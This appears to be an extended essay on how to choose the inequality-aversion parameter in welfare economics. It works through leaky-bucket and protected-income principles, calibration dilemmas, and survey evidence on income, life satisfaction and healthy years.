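Other principles concern the best allocation that a leaky bucket allows. Buchholz and Schumacher (2008), in *Discounting and Welfare Analysis Over Time*, studied two generations, the first of which can save for the second. Del Campo and colleagues restate their principles for a donor and a recipient. If a share s of each dollar arrives, an evaluator keeps transferring money until

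(donor's consumption / recipient's consumption)^η = 1/s

At that point the recipient's greater weight exactly offsets the leak.

The solidarity principle is that repairing the bucket should leave both people better off. Suppose the donor starts with 100 and the recipient with nothing, and three quarters of every transfer leaks away. At η = 0.5, the best allocation gives the donor 80 and the recipient 5. Repairing the bucket completely changes the best allocation to 50 each, so the donor loses 30. At η = 2, the donor has 33 and the recipient 17 before the repair, and both gain from it. The threshold is η = 1, where the donor keeps 50 however much leaks, so solidarity requires a value above 1. The threshold is higher if the recipient has some income of their own. For a donor who starts nine times as rich as the recipient, repairing the last small leak benefits both only if η exceeds 1.25.

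The no-envy principles limit how far apart the donor's and recipient's consumption may end up. If neither may have any reason to want the other's place, their consumption must be equal, which requires an infinite η. Buchholz and Schumacher consider this too strict, because the leak means the donor gives up more than the recipient receives. Their two weaker versions give η = 1 and η = 2. When a quarter of each transfer arrives, the recipient ends up with a quarter of the donor's consumption at η = 1 and half of it at η = 2. Choosing between the versions means deciding how much of the loss from the leak should fall on the recipient, which is largely the same question as choosing η.

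### How much of a person's income is protected

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a test in which two people, Ana and Ben, start with the same income, y, and neither is poor. Ben's income can rise without limit, but only if Ana's falls. The evaluator must decide how far Ana's income may fall for Ben's sake.

At η = 0.5, the total is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the incomes. If Ana and Ben each start with $30,000, that sum is the same when Ben has $120,000 and Ana has nothing. The evaluator would therefore approve taking everything Ana has if Ben's income rose to more than four times its present level. At η = 1, the evaluator ranks outcomes by the product of the incomes, and would let Ana's income fall to $3 if Ben's rose to more than $300 million. A large enough gain for Ben could justify reducing Ana's income to any positive amount, but not to zero.

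Above 1 the result changes, because Ben's contribution to the total, y^(1−η)/(1−η), is now a negative number that rises towards zero and can never pass it. The most that Ben's gain can do is to cancel his own negative term. Ana's term can then become at most twice as negative as it was, so her lowest permissible income z satisfies

z^(1−η) = 2 × y^(1−η)

z = 2^(1/(1−η)) × y

At η = 2 the protected share is 2^(−1), or half. At η = 3 it is 2^(−1/2), or about 71 per cent. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that the base of the power rises from 2 to 3 when two people gain without limit. By the same reasoning, it becomes 100 when 99 people gain.

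| η | Share protected against one gainer | Against two | Against 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| 3 | 71% | 58% | 10% |

Fleurbaey and Zambrano find it hard to defend sacrificing a person's whole income to create a billionaire, and conclude that η has to be above 1. They point out that 0.5 and 1 are common in applied work. Even higher values offer limited protection, though, because most policies affect far more than two people. If enough people gain, any finite η allows almost all of one person's income to be taken (last column).

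The protected amounts change when people start with unequal incomes. If Ana has 10 and Ben 40, then at η = 2 her income can fall no lower than 8, whatever Ben gains. If Ben makes the sacrifice instead, his income can also fall to 8, so the poorer person keeps at least 80 per cent of her income and the richer one at least 20 per cent of his. Between people who start equal, the Atkinson form protects the same share at every income. Fleurbaey and Zambrano prefer to protect a larger share for people with less, and construct another family of curves that does so above a chosen minimum income. With a minimum of $5,000 and a middling setting, that family protects half of an income of $20,000 and a quarter of an income of $80,000. The Kolm-Pollak form protects a smaller share for people with less, because it puts a fixed limit on the dollars a person can lose. Anyone whose income is below that limit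 has no protection.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect this test to elicit higher values than the leaky bucket does, partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain. The visible loss in the bucket is the money that disappears, which counts against helping the poorer person, whereas in their test it is Ana's ruin, which counts in favour of protecting her. This is a conjecture, though Del Campo and colleagues also suspect that loss aversion contributes to the low values implied by survey answers and aid decisions that single out a donor. A second distortion would also lower the bucket's results. Someone who approves large proportional exchanges needs a value of 2, but an analyst who applies the small-transfer formula to those approvals will record 1.

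Loss aversion may make the protected-income answers too high, depending on the reason for it. A priority-weighted total depends only on the levels people end up with, not on what they had before. If a respondent protects Ana because taking her money would wrong her, the answer mostly reflects a view about taking money rather than about inequality. An evaluator can check for this by leaving out the history and comparing two societies, one in which both people have $30,000 and one in which one person has $15,000 and the other is a billionaire. The original answer is evidence for a value of about 2 or more only if the respondent still prefers the first society in this comparison.

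### Calibration dilemmas

*Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2022) gives a reason to worry about high values, which have so far looked like the safer choice. It adapts economist Matthew Rabin's 2000 result that modest caution about small gambles commits a person to absurd caution about large ones.

The main version of the argument concerns well-being, where one unit can be thought of as a year of very happy life. Ann and Bob can both be at some level w, or Ann can be at w − 0.9 and Bob at w + 1. The unequal outcome has a sum 0.1 units larger, but many people would still prefer the equal one. Suppose an evaluator has this preference at every level w. Then any priority-weighted total that fits it, whatever the shape of its curve, also ranks everyone at w above an outcome with half the population at w − 8 and the other half above w, however far above.

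The mechanism is easiest to follow when the smaller change is 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the evaluator prefers 101 for both people to 100.5 and 102, then the unit from 101 to 102 counts for less than the half-unit from 100.5 to 101. Because the curve flattens, that half-unit counts for at most half of the unit from 100 to 101. If the same preference holds at every level, each unit counts for less than half of the one below it, and a unit gained at 149 counts for less than a 500-trillionth of a unit gained at 100. All the units above 100, however many there are, together count for less than twice the first. The first counts for less than the half-unit just below 100, so losing one unit from 100 outweighs every possible gain.

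Extreme rankings can remain even if small inequalities stop mattering once people are very well off. If an evaluator turns down a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1 only at levels up to 100, the total is still higher with everyone at 75 than with half the population at 55 and the other half at 1.67 million.

Because the Atkinson form depends on ratios, a single small choice creates the problem. An evaluator who prefers 100 each to 99.05 and 101 must, at every level, refuse to impose a 20 per cent loss on half the population, however much the other half would gain. That preference requires a parameter of at least about 5.3, at which the protected share against one gainer is already 85 per cent. The curve therefore puts a ceiling on how much one person's gain can count. Fleurbaey and Zambrano welcome this ceiling because it prevents a billionaire's enrichment from justifying a loss to Ana. Nebel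 and Stefánsson object to it when a modest loss to one person outweighs a gain that could make another person's life wonderful.

A version of the argument that uses money applies directly to η. Suppose an evaluator would rather leave two equally wealthy people as they are than take $500 from one and give the other $1,000, at every level of wealth up to $100,000. The evaluator must then prefer $75,000 each to $67,000 for one and $17 trillion for the other. Nebel and Stefánsson aim this case at utilitarians, who explain their dislike of unequal wealth by the fact that an extra dollar benefits people less as they get richer. Setting γ to zero and relying on ρ alone therefore doesn't avoid the dilemma.

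An evaluator using any of the values of η that the other tests suggest would permit the exchange in this case. At η = 2, the evaluator takes the $500 from one person to provide the other with $1,000 whenever both have more than $2,000. At η = 3, the threshold is about $3,000. An evaluator would need an η of about 96 to refuse the exchange between two people with $100,000 each.

Nebel and Stefánsson describe three possible responses. One is to give up priority-weighted totals and look for a theory that permits caution about small inequalities without implying extreme judgements about large ones. They hope this succeeds but are somewhat pessimistic, because the best-known rival, the generalised Gini family, which weights people by their rank in the distribution, faces its own dilemma. In a population of 10,000, an evaluator who uses a generalised Gini function and makes the first choice above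 for each pair of neighbours in the ranking must refuse a loss of 2 units to half the people even if the other half would gain more than 10^229 units each.

The evaluator could also accept the extreme conclusions, but would then find it hard to explain why leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off, is too extreme. Prioritarians usually present their view as a moderate alternative to leximin.

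The remaining option is to accept the small unequal exchanges. This is compatible with a positive parameter, but Nebel and Stefánsson think it removes much of the reason for wanting one. If a tenth of a unit of extra well-being is enough to justify an inequality between Ann and Bob, they would rather bet on utilitarianism. That seems too quick if the weights are moderate Atkinson weights. Two people who are almost equally well off have almost equal weights, so a small gain in total well-being can justify a small inequality between them. The case for priority rests on pairs like Okun's, with a ninefold gap in income.

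### The range that remains

| Judgement | Value of η that it requires |
|---|---|
| A lossless transfer that narrows a gap is an improvement | above 0 |
| Okun's limit of 60 per cent, with a donor nine times as rich | about 0.42 |
| Proportional exchanges measured on final incomes are improvements | 1 or more |
| Repairing the bucket benefits both people, when the recipient starts with nothing | above 1 |
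| Some of one person's income is safe from another's gain | above 1 |
| Proportional exchanges measured on initial incomes are improvements | above 2 |
| At least half of one person's income is safe from another's gain | 2 or more |
| A large enough gain to one person can justify a 20 per cent loss to another | below about 4.1 |

Most of these judgements set a minimum for η. Del Campo and colleagues found that none of the principles in the literature they reviewed sets an upper limit, so a ceiling has to come from intuitions about very large gains, like the one in the last row. An evaluator who accepts the weaker proportional principle, solidarity and the last row can choose any η between 1 and about 4. At a fivefold income gap, the largest tolerable leak over that range runs from 80 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

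Okun's own answer falls outside that range, and changing the shape of the curve would not bring it inside. His limit implies that a dollar at an income of $45,000 counts 0.4 times as much as a dollar at $5,000. Suppose two people have $10,000 each, and one income is halved so that the other can rise to $45,000. If a dollar at $5,000 counts as 1, the loser's $5,000 counts for at most 5,000, while the winner's $35,000 counts for at least 14,000. Every priority-weighted social welfare function consistent with Okun's limit therefore approves the exchange. Someone who wants to stop at a 60 per cent leak and also reject this exchange has to revise one of those judgements, and the value of η depends on which one they revise.

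## Asking people about income inequality

Okun set his own limit at a leak of 60 per cent and left readers to choose theirs. Economists have since surveyed students and national samples, mostly with two kinds of question. A transfer question asks whether a leaky transfer is acceptable. A society question asks which of two income distributions is better, one more equal and the other richer on average. An analyst can turn either answer into a value of income inequality aversion, η, but society questions produce much higher values. Layard and Oparina put the usual results at 0.1 to 0.5 for transfer questions and at 1 to over 3 for society questions. When the donor is five times as rich as the recipient, the largest acceptable leak is between 15 and 55 per cent for values in the lower range and 80 per cent or more for values in the higher range.

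Because respondents in these surveys judge incomes, their answers measure η, not γ.

### Transfer questions

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, gave leaky-bucket tasks to several groups of students in Australia and Israel. In one task, a tax takes $1,000 from a person ten times as rich as another. Administration uses up part of the money, and the student decides how much has to reach the poorer person for the tax to be worthwhile. Other surveys find this threshold by having the respondent consider a transfer with no leak, then transfers with larger and larger leaks, until the answer changes from yes to no.

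Suppose a student wants at least $500 of the $1,000 to reach the poorer person. A dollar for the poorer person then counts twice as much as a dollar for the richer one. Since the richer person has ten times as much, 10^η = 2, so η is about 0.30. The table converts other answers in the same way, assuming that $1,000 is small compared with what either person has.

| Smallest amount that must arrive, out of $1,000 | η |
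|---|---|
| $800 | 0.10 |
| $500 | 0.30 |
| $333 | 0.48 |
| $250 | 0.60 |
| $100 | 1 |
| $10 | 2 |
| $1 | 3 |

Values of η may be low partly because people answer in familiar fractions. A student who thinks in halves, thirds and quarters can't register an η above 0.6. To register an η of 2, a student would have to accept $10 out of $1,000, which seems a strange answer to a question about a tax.

Amiel and colleagues reported that they could estimate inequality aversion with some precision, and that their estimates were much lower than the values economists typically use to measure inequality or design taxes. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objected that the experiment does not let students perceive inequality as the Atkinson and Gini measures define it, and that it forces them to behave as if they liked inequality. Precise estimates do not rule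 out these problems, because people can answer consistently even when a question measures the wrong thing.

There is also some doubt about whether people react to the leak at all. *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (Beckman, Formby and colleagues, 2004) reports leaky-bucket experiments in which subjects at some point learned their own place in the distribution. Once they knew it, the amount lost had little effect on their choices, and they showed considerable dislike of gains to others, whether richer or poorer. Richer American men were the least likely to support transfers that reduced inequality. If someone accepts or refuses a transfer whatever the leak, the η an analyst calculates depends mainly on which leaks the researcher offered.

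### Society questions

In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) asked people to choose between hypothetical societies for an imaginary grandchild to live in. Choosing for a grandchild makes the respondent's present income less relevant. On average, respondents were fairly averse to inequality and cared strongly about how a person's income compares with other people's. The same economists used a grandchild again in a 2005 study, and their later estimates fall in the range from 1 to over 3.

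A question from Finland shows how the conversion works. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) asked people to imagine wage negotiations with two possible results. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, give the monthly wages:

| | Low earner | Average earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society 1 | €1,570 | €2,340 | €3,480 |
| Society 2 | €1,280 | €2,580 | €5,190 |

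To interpret a choice between them, an analyst looks for the η at which the two societies are equally good. If these three earners are the whole society, the equally distributed equivalents are:

| η | Society 1 | Society 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €2,463 | €3,017 |
| 1 | €2,338 | €2,578 |
| 2 | €2,220 | €2,203 |
| 3 | €2,115 | €1,939 |

The two societies rank equally at an η of about 1.9. Someone who chooses society 1 has a higher η, and someone who chooses society 2 has a lower one. One answer gives only a bound on η, so researchers present several pairs of societies, either to the same person or to different groups.

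The bound also depends on an assumption that respondents never see. Pirttilä and Uusitalo calibrated the wages to the actual Finnish distribution, with the three earners representing a whole workforce, and designed this pair so that someone with an η of 1 would be indifferent. A respondent who pictured only the three earners would be indifferent at an η of 1.9. The same answer can therefore imply an η above 1 or above 1.9, depending on whether the respondent pictured a whole workforce or only three people.

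Other researchers have asked people about real income distributions. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2020) used Canada's. *Siblings, not triplets*, the 2009 survey of more than 3,000 people, used the distribution across the world. Del Campo and colleagues report that its estimates are between 2 and 3.

*Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment* (Venmans and Groom, 2021) reports a similar mean, 2.9, but for environmental quality rather than income. Respondents assessed hypothetical projects that affected air pollution, recreational forest or soil fertility, in situations where some people already had a better environment than others. The 2.9 applies to inequality between people at one time. For inequality between periods, the mean was 2.0 when environmental quality was declining and 1.4 when it was improving. An analyst who uses 2.9 for a tax reform assumes that people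 dislike inequality in money as much as inequality in air, forests and soil, which the survey did not test.

### Two answers from the same people

Comparisons between studies do not show whether the gap comes from the questions or from the people who answered them. Pirttilä and Uusitalo settled this by asking every participant in a representative Finnish survey one question of each kind.

Their transfer question proposed a higher tax on people with more than €3,300 a month after tax, to benefit people with less than €800. High earners might work less, and administration would use up some of the money, so only €25 of every €100 paid would reach low earners. The two incomes are the averages for the top and bottom tenths of the population, so the donors have about 4.1 times the recipients' income. By the tolerable-leak formula, accepting this proposal requires an η of about 1 or more. Other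 participants saw leaks corresponding to η values of 0.5, 2 and 3.

At η = 0.5, about half of the money would arrive, and a majority refused the transfer. Refusals were more common at the larger leaks, so the median respondent's η on this question is below 0.5. On the wage question, most respondents preferred the more equal society at all four of the same values, so the median there is above 3.

Moving from society 2 to society 1 costs the high earner €1,710 and the average earner €240, and the low earner gains €290. With equal numbers of each, 85 per cent of the money taken from the high and average earners is lost. Most people who saw this pair preferred society 1, but most of the same group contradicted that choice by refusing a tax that would lose 75 per cent of its revenue.

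### Explaining the gap

The range of possible answers can't explain the gap between the two questions in Finland, because both covered the same values. But it does hide the size of the gap, since the design could not distinguish a median of 0.4 from one of 0.1, or 3.1 from 10. In surveys that let respondents name an amount, people may choose familiar fractions, which would further lower the results of transfer questions.

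Del Campo and colleagues suspect that much of the difference arises because transfer questions have an identifiable loser. In a transfer question a particular person or group pays, whereas in a society question incomes differ between two places and nobody has to give anything up. The world survey in *Siblings, not triplets* supports this explanation. Studies of foreign aid, where the paying country is known, give low values, but the world survey gave high ones, even though the people who would benefit from more equality were mostly strangers in other countries. If distance from the recipients were the main cause, the world survey should have given low values too.

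Loss aversion could explain why a visible loser matters, and its effect can be calculated. Suppose respondents count a loss λ times as much as an equal gain. They then accept a small transfer with leak b, from someone r times as rich, only if

(1 − b) × r^η > λ

An analyst who ignores loss aversion (λ) underestimates inequality aversion by ln λ / ln r. If λ is 2, a common result in experiments with money, and r is 4.1, as in Finland, the error is about 0.5, so a person whose true value is 1 would appear to have a value of about 0.5. Ordinary loss aversion can therefore explain the gap between the top of the usual range for transfer questions and the bottom of the range for society questions.

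Loss aversion can't account for the Finnish results. Raising a measured value from 0.5 to 3 would take a λ of about 35. Loss aversion may also affect answers to the wage question in the opposite direction, because Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that its wording makes the more equal society look like the starting point. The low earner would then be the one who loses. Even if loss aversion lowered one answer and raised the other by the same amount, λ would have to be about 6. Venmans and Groom did find higher inequality aversion for losses than for gains, as one would expect if people particularly mind losses to those who already have less.

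Concern for one's own risk could inflate the answers to society questions. Behind a veil of ignorance, where respondents don't know which position they or their grandchildren will have, even a selfish person may prefer the more equal society as insurance. The answer then partly measures risk aversion. A survey can remove this motive by stating what the grandchild will earn in each society, so that only other people's incomes are uncertain. The 2005 grandchild study, the Canadian study and *Siblings, not triplets* all controlled for risk aversion in some way, and their estimates are still in the higher range. Pirttilä and Uusitalo's wage question had no veil, yet it gave the highest median. Insurance probably explains some of the higher values in surveys that do not control for it, but it does not explain most of the gap.

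The remaining explanation is that respondents were thinking about different issues. The tax question mentioned reduced work effort, which may have made people think that effort deserves its reward, whereas the wage question may have seemed to be about bargaining between employers and employees. Pirttilä and Uusitalo favour this kind of explanation. Schokkaert and Tarroux connect it with distrust of government. They describe American experiments by Kuziemko and colleagues (2015), in which information about growing inequality made people more concerned about it but barely changed their support for redistributive policies. Support did change when the researchers prompted people to think about how government works or told them about specific policy measures. Someone who expects the state to waste the money may reject the tax for that reason, whatever leak the question states, and the analyst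 will record a low η.

One reason to give society questions more weight than transfer questions is that they come closer to comparing only final levels, as a priority-weighted total does. But a median above 3 is hard to take at face value. If η were 3, most Finns would support taxing the top tenth to help the bottom tenth even if 98 per cent of the revenue were lost, yet they refused to support it when half was lost. I don't expect any single value of η to reconcile these answers.

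### Whether the answers fit the Atkinson form

The Atkinson form implies that people tolerate larger leaks when the income gap is wider. A Swedish experiment, *A pilot test of using the veil of ignorance approach* (1995), found no such pattern. Participants chose between societies that differed in income per head and in how it was distributed. They were willing to give up 1 krona in the richer group for 0.35 kronor in the poorer group, and this rate did not depend on the size of the gap between the groups. An analyst who converts that fixed rate into η gets a different value for each gap:

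| Richer group's income as a multiple of the poorer group's | η implied by giving up 1 krona for 0.35 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.46 |

Two researchers could survey the same people and report values of the inequality-aversion parameter that differ by a factor of three if one asked about a twofold income gap and the other about a tenfold gap.

A rule based on rank fits this behaviour better. The social welfare function behind the Gini index weights people by their income rank. For four people, from poorest to richest, the weights are in the proportions 7, 5, 3 and 1. For two people they are 3 and 1, however far apart the incomes are, so the evaluator would accept a loss of 1 krona to the richer person for a gain of 0.33 kronor to the poorer one. For two groups of equal size, that is very close to the Swedish answer. Amiel and colleagues also found that a welfare function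 based on the Gini measure generally fitted their students' answers better than the alternatives they tried.

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested the two forms in an online experiment with 1,028 people representative of the French population. Participants compared pairs of income distributions and judged which was more unequal. For each participant, Aymeric and Magdalou then estimated an Atkinson-type curve and an extended Gini function, in which one parameter controls how steeply the weights fall with rank. The extended Gini function fitted better for 70 per cent of participants.

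Many answers fit neither form because they conflict with the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, which holds that a lossless transfer reduces inequality if it narrows the gap between two people. Participants' choices agreed with the principle in only 38 per cent of cases. Aymeric and Magdalou illustrate why with four people whose incomes are 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the third person gives 1 unit to the second, the incomes become 1, 3, 4 and 6. The gap between those two narrows, but the poorest person falls further behind the second, and the richest contributes nothing. Agreement rose to 62 per cent for transfers in which everyone poorer than a recipient also gained and everyone richer than a donor also paid.

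Earlier work by Amiel and Cowell, which Schokkaert and Tarroux summarize, found similar results among 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel. Asked which of two income lists would make a community better off, 47 per cent gave answers that agreed with the transfer principle. When the question stated the principle in words, only 33 per cent endorsed it. Almost all of the students did approve a transfer from the very richest person to the very poorest. Their doubts concerned transfers in the middle of the distribution, which suggests that they were considering the incomes of people who took no part in the transfer. Those incomes can't affect whether a transfer raises a priority-weighted total.

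Only about 54 per cent of the students agreed that raising one person's income, with nobody else's changed, makes the community better off. They disagreed mainly about gains to people near the top. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues calculated from their respondents' concern about relative income that extra income for one person can lower total welfare, even when that person's income is far from extreme. An Atkinson total over incomes always rises in such cases, whatever the value of η. A total over well-being could fall if a rich person's gain makes others feel poorer and so reduces their well-being. Some of the conflict between these responses and the formula may therefore come from applying it to income rather than well-being.

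### What a mean or median represents

Researchers can estimate an η even for someone whose answers do not follow the Atkinson form. When Aymeric and Magdalou fitted a single-parameter curve to each person's answers, more than 80 per cent of the French participants who passed four comprehension questions had a curve that obeyed the transfer principle. When they instead estimated the rank weights point by point, only between 10 and 36 per cent of participants had weights that obeyed the principle, depending on the estimation method. A positive η can therefore describe the general direction of a person's answers while predicting many individual answers incorrectly.

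Averaging people's answers can produce an η that nobody holds, and the result depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose half of a sample has an η of 0.2 and the other half has 3. The mean η is 1.6. For a fivefold income gap, averaging the tolerable leaks (28 and 99 per cent) and converting the result back to η gives 0.62. Doing the same with the weights on the poorer person's dollar (1.4 and 125) gives 2.6.

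A median avoids this problem, because the person in the middle stays in the middle whether the analyst ranks people by η, by leak or by weight. It also has a political meaning, because if everyone in the sample voted on a particular leaky transfer according to their own η, the majority would side with the median respondent. But it doesn't measure how far apart the two halves are, and the Finnish results show that the same population can have one median for taxes and another for wages.

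Median responses can also follow a standard pattern that individual responses do not. In France, the median participant's weights almost matched those of the Gini index, but functions that obey the transfer principle described individual participants poorly. By contrast, *Parameterizing standard measures of income and health inequality using choice experiments* found that the median person in a representative Swedish sample gave more weight to the poor than the Gini index of income does.

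### Checking an income survey

Before using a value of η from a survey, an analyst can check the following points.

- Whether respondents saw actual incomes. Kuhn (2013) found that eastern Germans wanted more redistribution than western Germans, but only because they thought existing wages were more unequal. Both groups wanted the same final degree of inequality.
- Who loses, and from what starting point. Presenting the same two distributions twice, each time with a different one as the status quo, would show how much the starting point matters.
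- Why money leaks away. Lost work effort, administration and corruption may prompt different answers even when the amounts are identical.
- Whether respondents had a stake in the outcome, through their own income or through an unknown position in the society they chose.
- Which values of η the answers could reveal. A median beyond the lowest or highest value on offer is only a bound.
- Whether the survey used more than one income gap. If the estimated η falls as the gap widens, the Atkinson form does not fit.
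- Whether respondents understood the task. In the French experiment, agreement with the transfer principle was 52 per cent among those who passed the comprehension questions, compared with 38 per cent overall.
- Who answered. Students can handle complicated questions, but only a representative sample can support a claim about what the public thinks.
- Whether the published figure is a mean or a median, and how widely individual values vary around it.

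## Asking people about health and life satisfaction

Income surveys measure η, so to estimate γ, researchers have to ask about something closer to well-being than money. Two recent British surveys used life satisfaction, and a longer series of studies has used years of healthy life. Their estimates run from about 0.5 to almost 29. Much of that range comes from differences in how far apart the questions set the levels of life satisfaction or health, rather than from disagreement about how much priority the worse off should get.

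### Rating a one-point gain

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov put Layard and Oparina's questions to 2,068 adults, a representative sample of the UK population. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and read how the rest of the country had answered. They then judged how important it is to help someone move up by one point from various starting levels. The survey fixed the importance of moving from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents rated each higher step on a slider from 0 ("not at all important") to 100 ("very important").

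| Step | Median rating | Weight at γ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

If the weight is level^(−γ), plotting the logarithm of the weight against the logarithm of the level gives a straight line with slope −γ. Layard and Oparina fitted this line to the individual ratings by median regression, which limits the influence of extreme answers, and estimated γ at 0.48. With that value, the priority-weighted total is close to a sum of the square roots of people's levels.

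The formula matches the median ratings at both ends of the scale but is up to 10 points too low in the middle. Respondents valued a point for someone at 4 about 60 per cent more than a point for someone at 8, whereas γ = 0.48 implies 39 per cent more. An analyst who needs weights only for this scale could use the medians directly instead of γ.

The estimate also depends on how the data are analysed. Layard and Oparina left out the step from 2 to 3 because respondents did not choose its rating, and including it lowers γ to 0.39. They also dropped 353 ratings of zero, which have no logarithm, and recoding them instead gives 0.42. Ordinary regression, which estimates the mean instead of the median, gives 0.62. Across this range, a point for someone at 2 counts between 1.8 and 2.5 times as much as a point for someone at 9.

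Comprehension made a bigger difference.

| "Did the questions make sense to you?" | Share of respondents | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 21% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.68 |
| 5 (completely) | 27% | 0.61 |

People who struggled with the questions tended to give every step the same rating, which produces a γ of about zero. Layard and Oparina therefore suspect that 0.48 understates the public's aversion to inequality. That is plausible, but someone who thinks a point is worth the same to everybody would also give equal ratings, and might well report that the question made no sense. Excluding confused respondents would also raise the share of graduates in the sample, because graduates found the questions clearer.

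People who were more satisfied with their own lives were less averse to inequality. The estimated inequality-aversion parameter was 0.53 among those who rated their lives at 7, 0.24 at 9 and 0.14 at 10. Self-interest could explain this, since the most satisfied people gain least from giving priority to the least satisfied. Aversion was higher among people with higher incomes, however, at 0.54 for households on £60,000 or more and 0.44 for those below £20,000.

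A more basic doubt is whether a slider measures a trade-off at all. Layard and Oparina compare a policy that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 with one that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Using the median ratings, the first policy scores 100,000 and the second 75,000, but no respondent had to make such a choice. The slider's labels also discourage ratings that imply a high γ. To express γ = 2, a respondent would have to rate the step from 9 to 10 at 5 out of 100, in effect calling it almost unimportant.

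### Gambles over life satisfaction

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 UK adults to make choices instead. Participants read descriptions of five lives that differed in work, relationships and physical fitness. The median participant rated these lives at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

In the societal questions, participants acted as policymakers. One policy would give everyone the same life, for example the one rated 6. The other would give most people the life rated 8 and the rest the life rated 4. The share of losers started at one in two and fell, through one in five, one in ten and one in a hundred, as far as one in a million, until the participant accepted the unequal policy. If someone is indifferent when a share p of people lose, then

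value of the step from 4 to 6 = (1 − p)/p × value of the step from 6 to 8

The median participant refused the unequal policy when one person in five would lose and accepted it when one in ten would. Cooper and colleagues put the point of indifference at about 14 per cent losing, which implies that the lower step was worth about 6.1 times the higher one. When participants gambled with their own lives in a medical setting, the median ratio was only 2.2.

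Layard and Oparina compared the two studies by setting the move from 2 to 4 at 100 in both. The ratios between steps multiply, so even moderate ratios give the top of the scale very little weight. When each person's societal answers are combined, the median respondent values each two-point step four times as much as the next one. At that ratio, the move from 2 to 4 is worth 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the move from 8 to 10. The table also shows the γ that would produce each result.

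| Source of the weights | Value of 8 to 10, if 2 to 4 is worth 100 | Matching γ |
|---|---|---|
| Layard and Oparina's median ratings | 54 | 0.5 |
| Cooper and colleagues, corrected for small probabilities | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Cooper and colleagues, without the correction | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Cooper and colleagues, median societal ratio of 4 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Cooper and colleagues, median personal ratio of 2.2 | 9.4 | 2.1 |

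The last row shows that people's choices between gambles imply steep weights even when the outcomes affect only themselves. Attitudes to risk could also affect the societal answers, because participants were told that the policy would apply to them but not whether they would win or lose. Willingness to take risks for oneself and for society was strongly correlated (r = 0.62). If risk were the only motive, the two sets of answers would match, but 73 per cent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives.

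How much of the steepness counts as priority depends on what the personal gambles measure. A follower of Harsanyi would treat them as evidence of how much each level of life satisfaction is worth to the person living it. On that view, γ should reflect only what remains after dividing the societal ratio by the personal one. Dividing 4 × 4 × 4 by 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2 leaves about 6, so the move from 8 to 10 would be worth roughly 17 if the move from 2 to 4 is worth 100. An analyst who fits γ to the whole societal curve treats caution that people also show about their own lives as concern for others.

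The method probably exaggerates both kinds of aversion because people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. With weights typical of an earlier experiment by Gonzalez and Wu, a 14 per cent chance of losing affects a decision as if it were about 26 per cent. Cooper and colleagues tested the effect on the equally distributed equivalent of life satisfaction in the UK, where the mean was 7.45. Based on the societal answers, the equivalent was between 5.7 and 6.5, up to 1.8 points below the mean. After they corrected for probability weighting, the largest shortfall was 0.74 points. The correction is a guess for the rarest outcomes, since nobody has measured how people weight probabilities below one in a hundred.

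Seven of the eight shares on offer were also below one half, so a participant who answered carelessly was likely to look averse to inequality. Loss aversion lowers the inequality-aversion values from leaky-bucket questions but raises them here, because the losers end up with the worst lives.

If sliders bias estimates of γ downward and gambles bias them upward, a value between 0.5 and 1.8 is more believable than either study's headline result. Although their estimates differ, both studies found that most people give extra weight to the worst off. In the gambles, 87 per cent of participants did so, whatever their politics.

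### Trading years of healthy life

Health economists have mostly used one questionnaire. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) gave it to an online sample in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*. Respondents were told that people in the richest fifth of the population could expect 74 years in full health and people in the poorest fifth 62. They chose between programme A, which would add 7 years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest, and programme B, which would add 3 years for the richest and, in the first question, 8 for the poorest. Over seven questions, programme B's gain for the poorest fell from 8 years to 2, and the researchers recorded when each person switched from B to A.

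Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) used the same numbers in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* and calculated what each switch implies.

| Years that B must add for the poorest fifth to equal A | Total years given up | γ | Weight on a small gain to the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.86 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.36 | 2.6 |
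| 4 | 3 | 7.43 | 3.7 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 4 | infinite | infinite |

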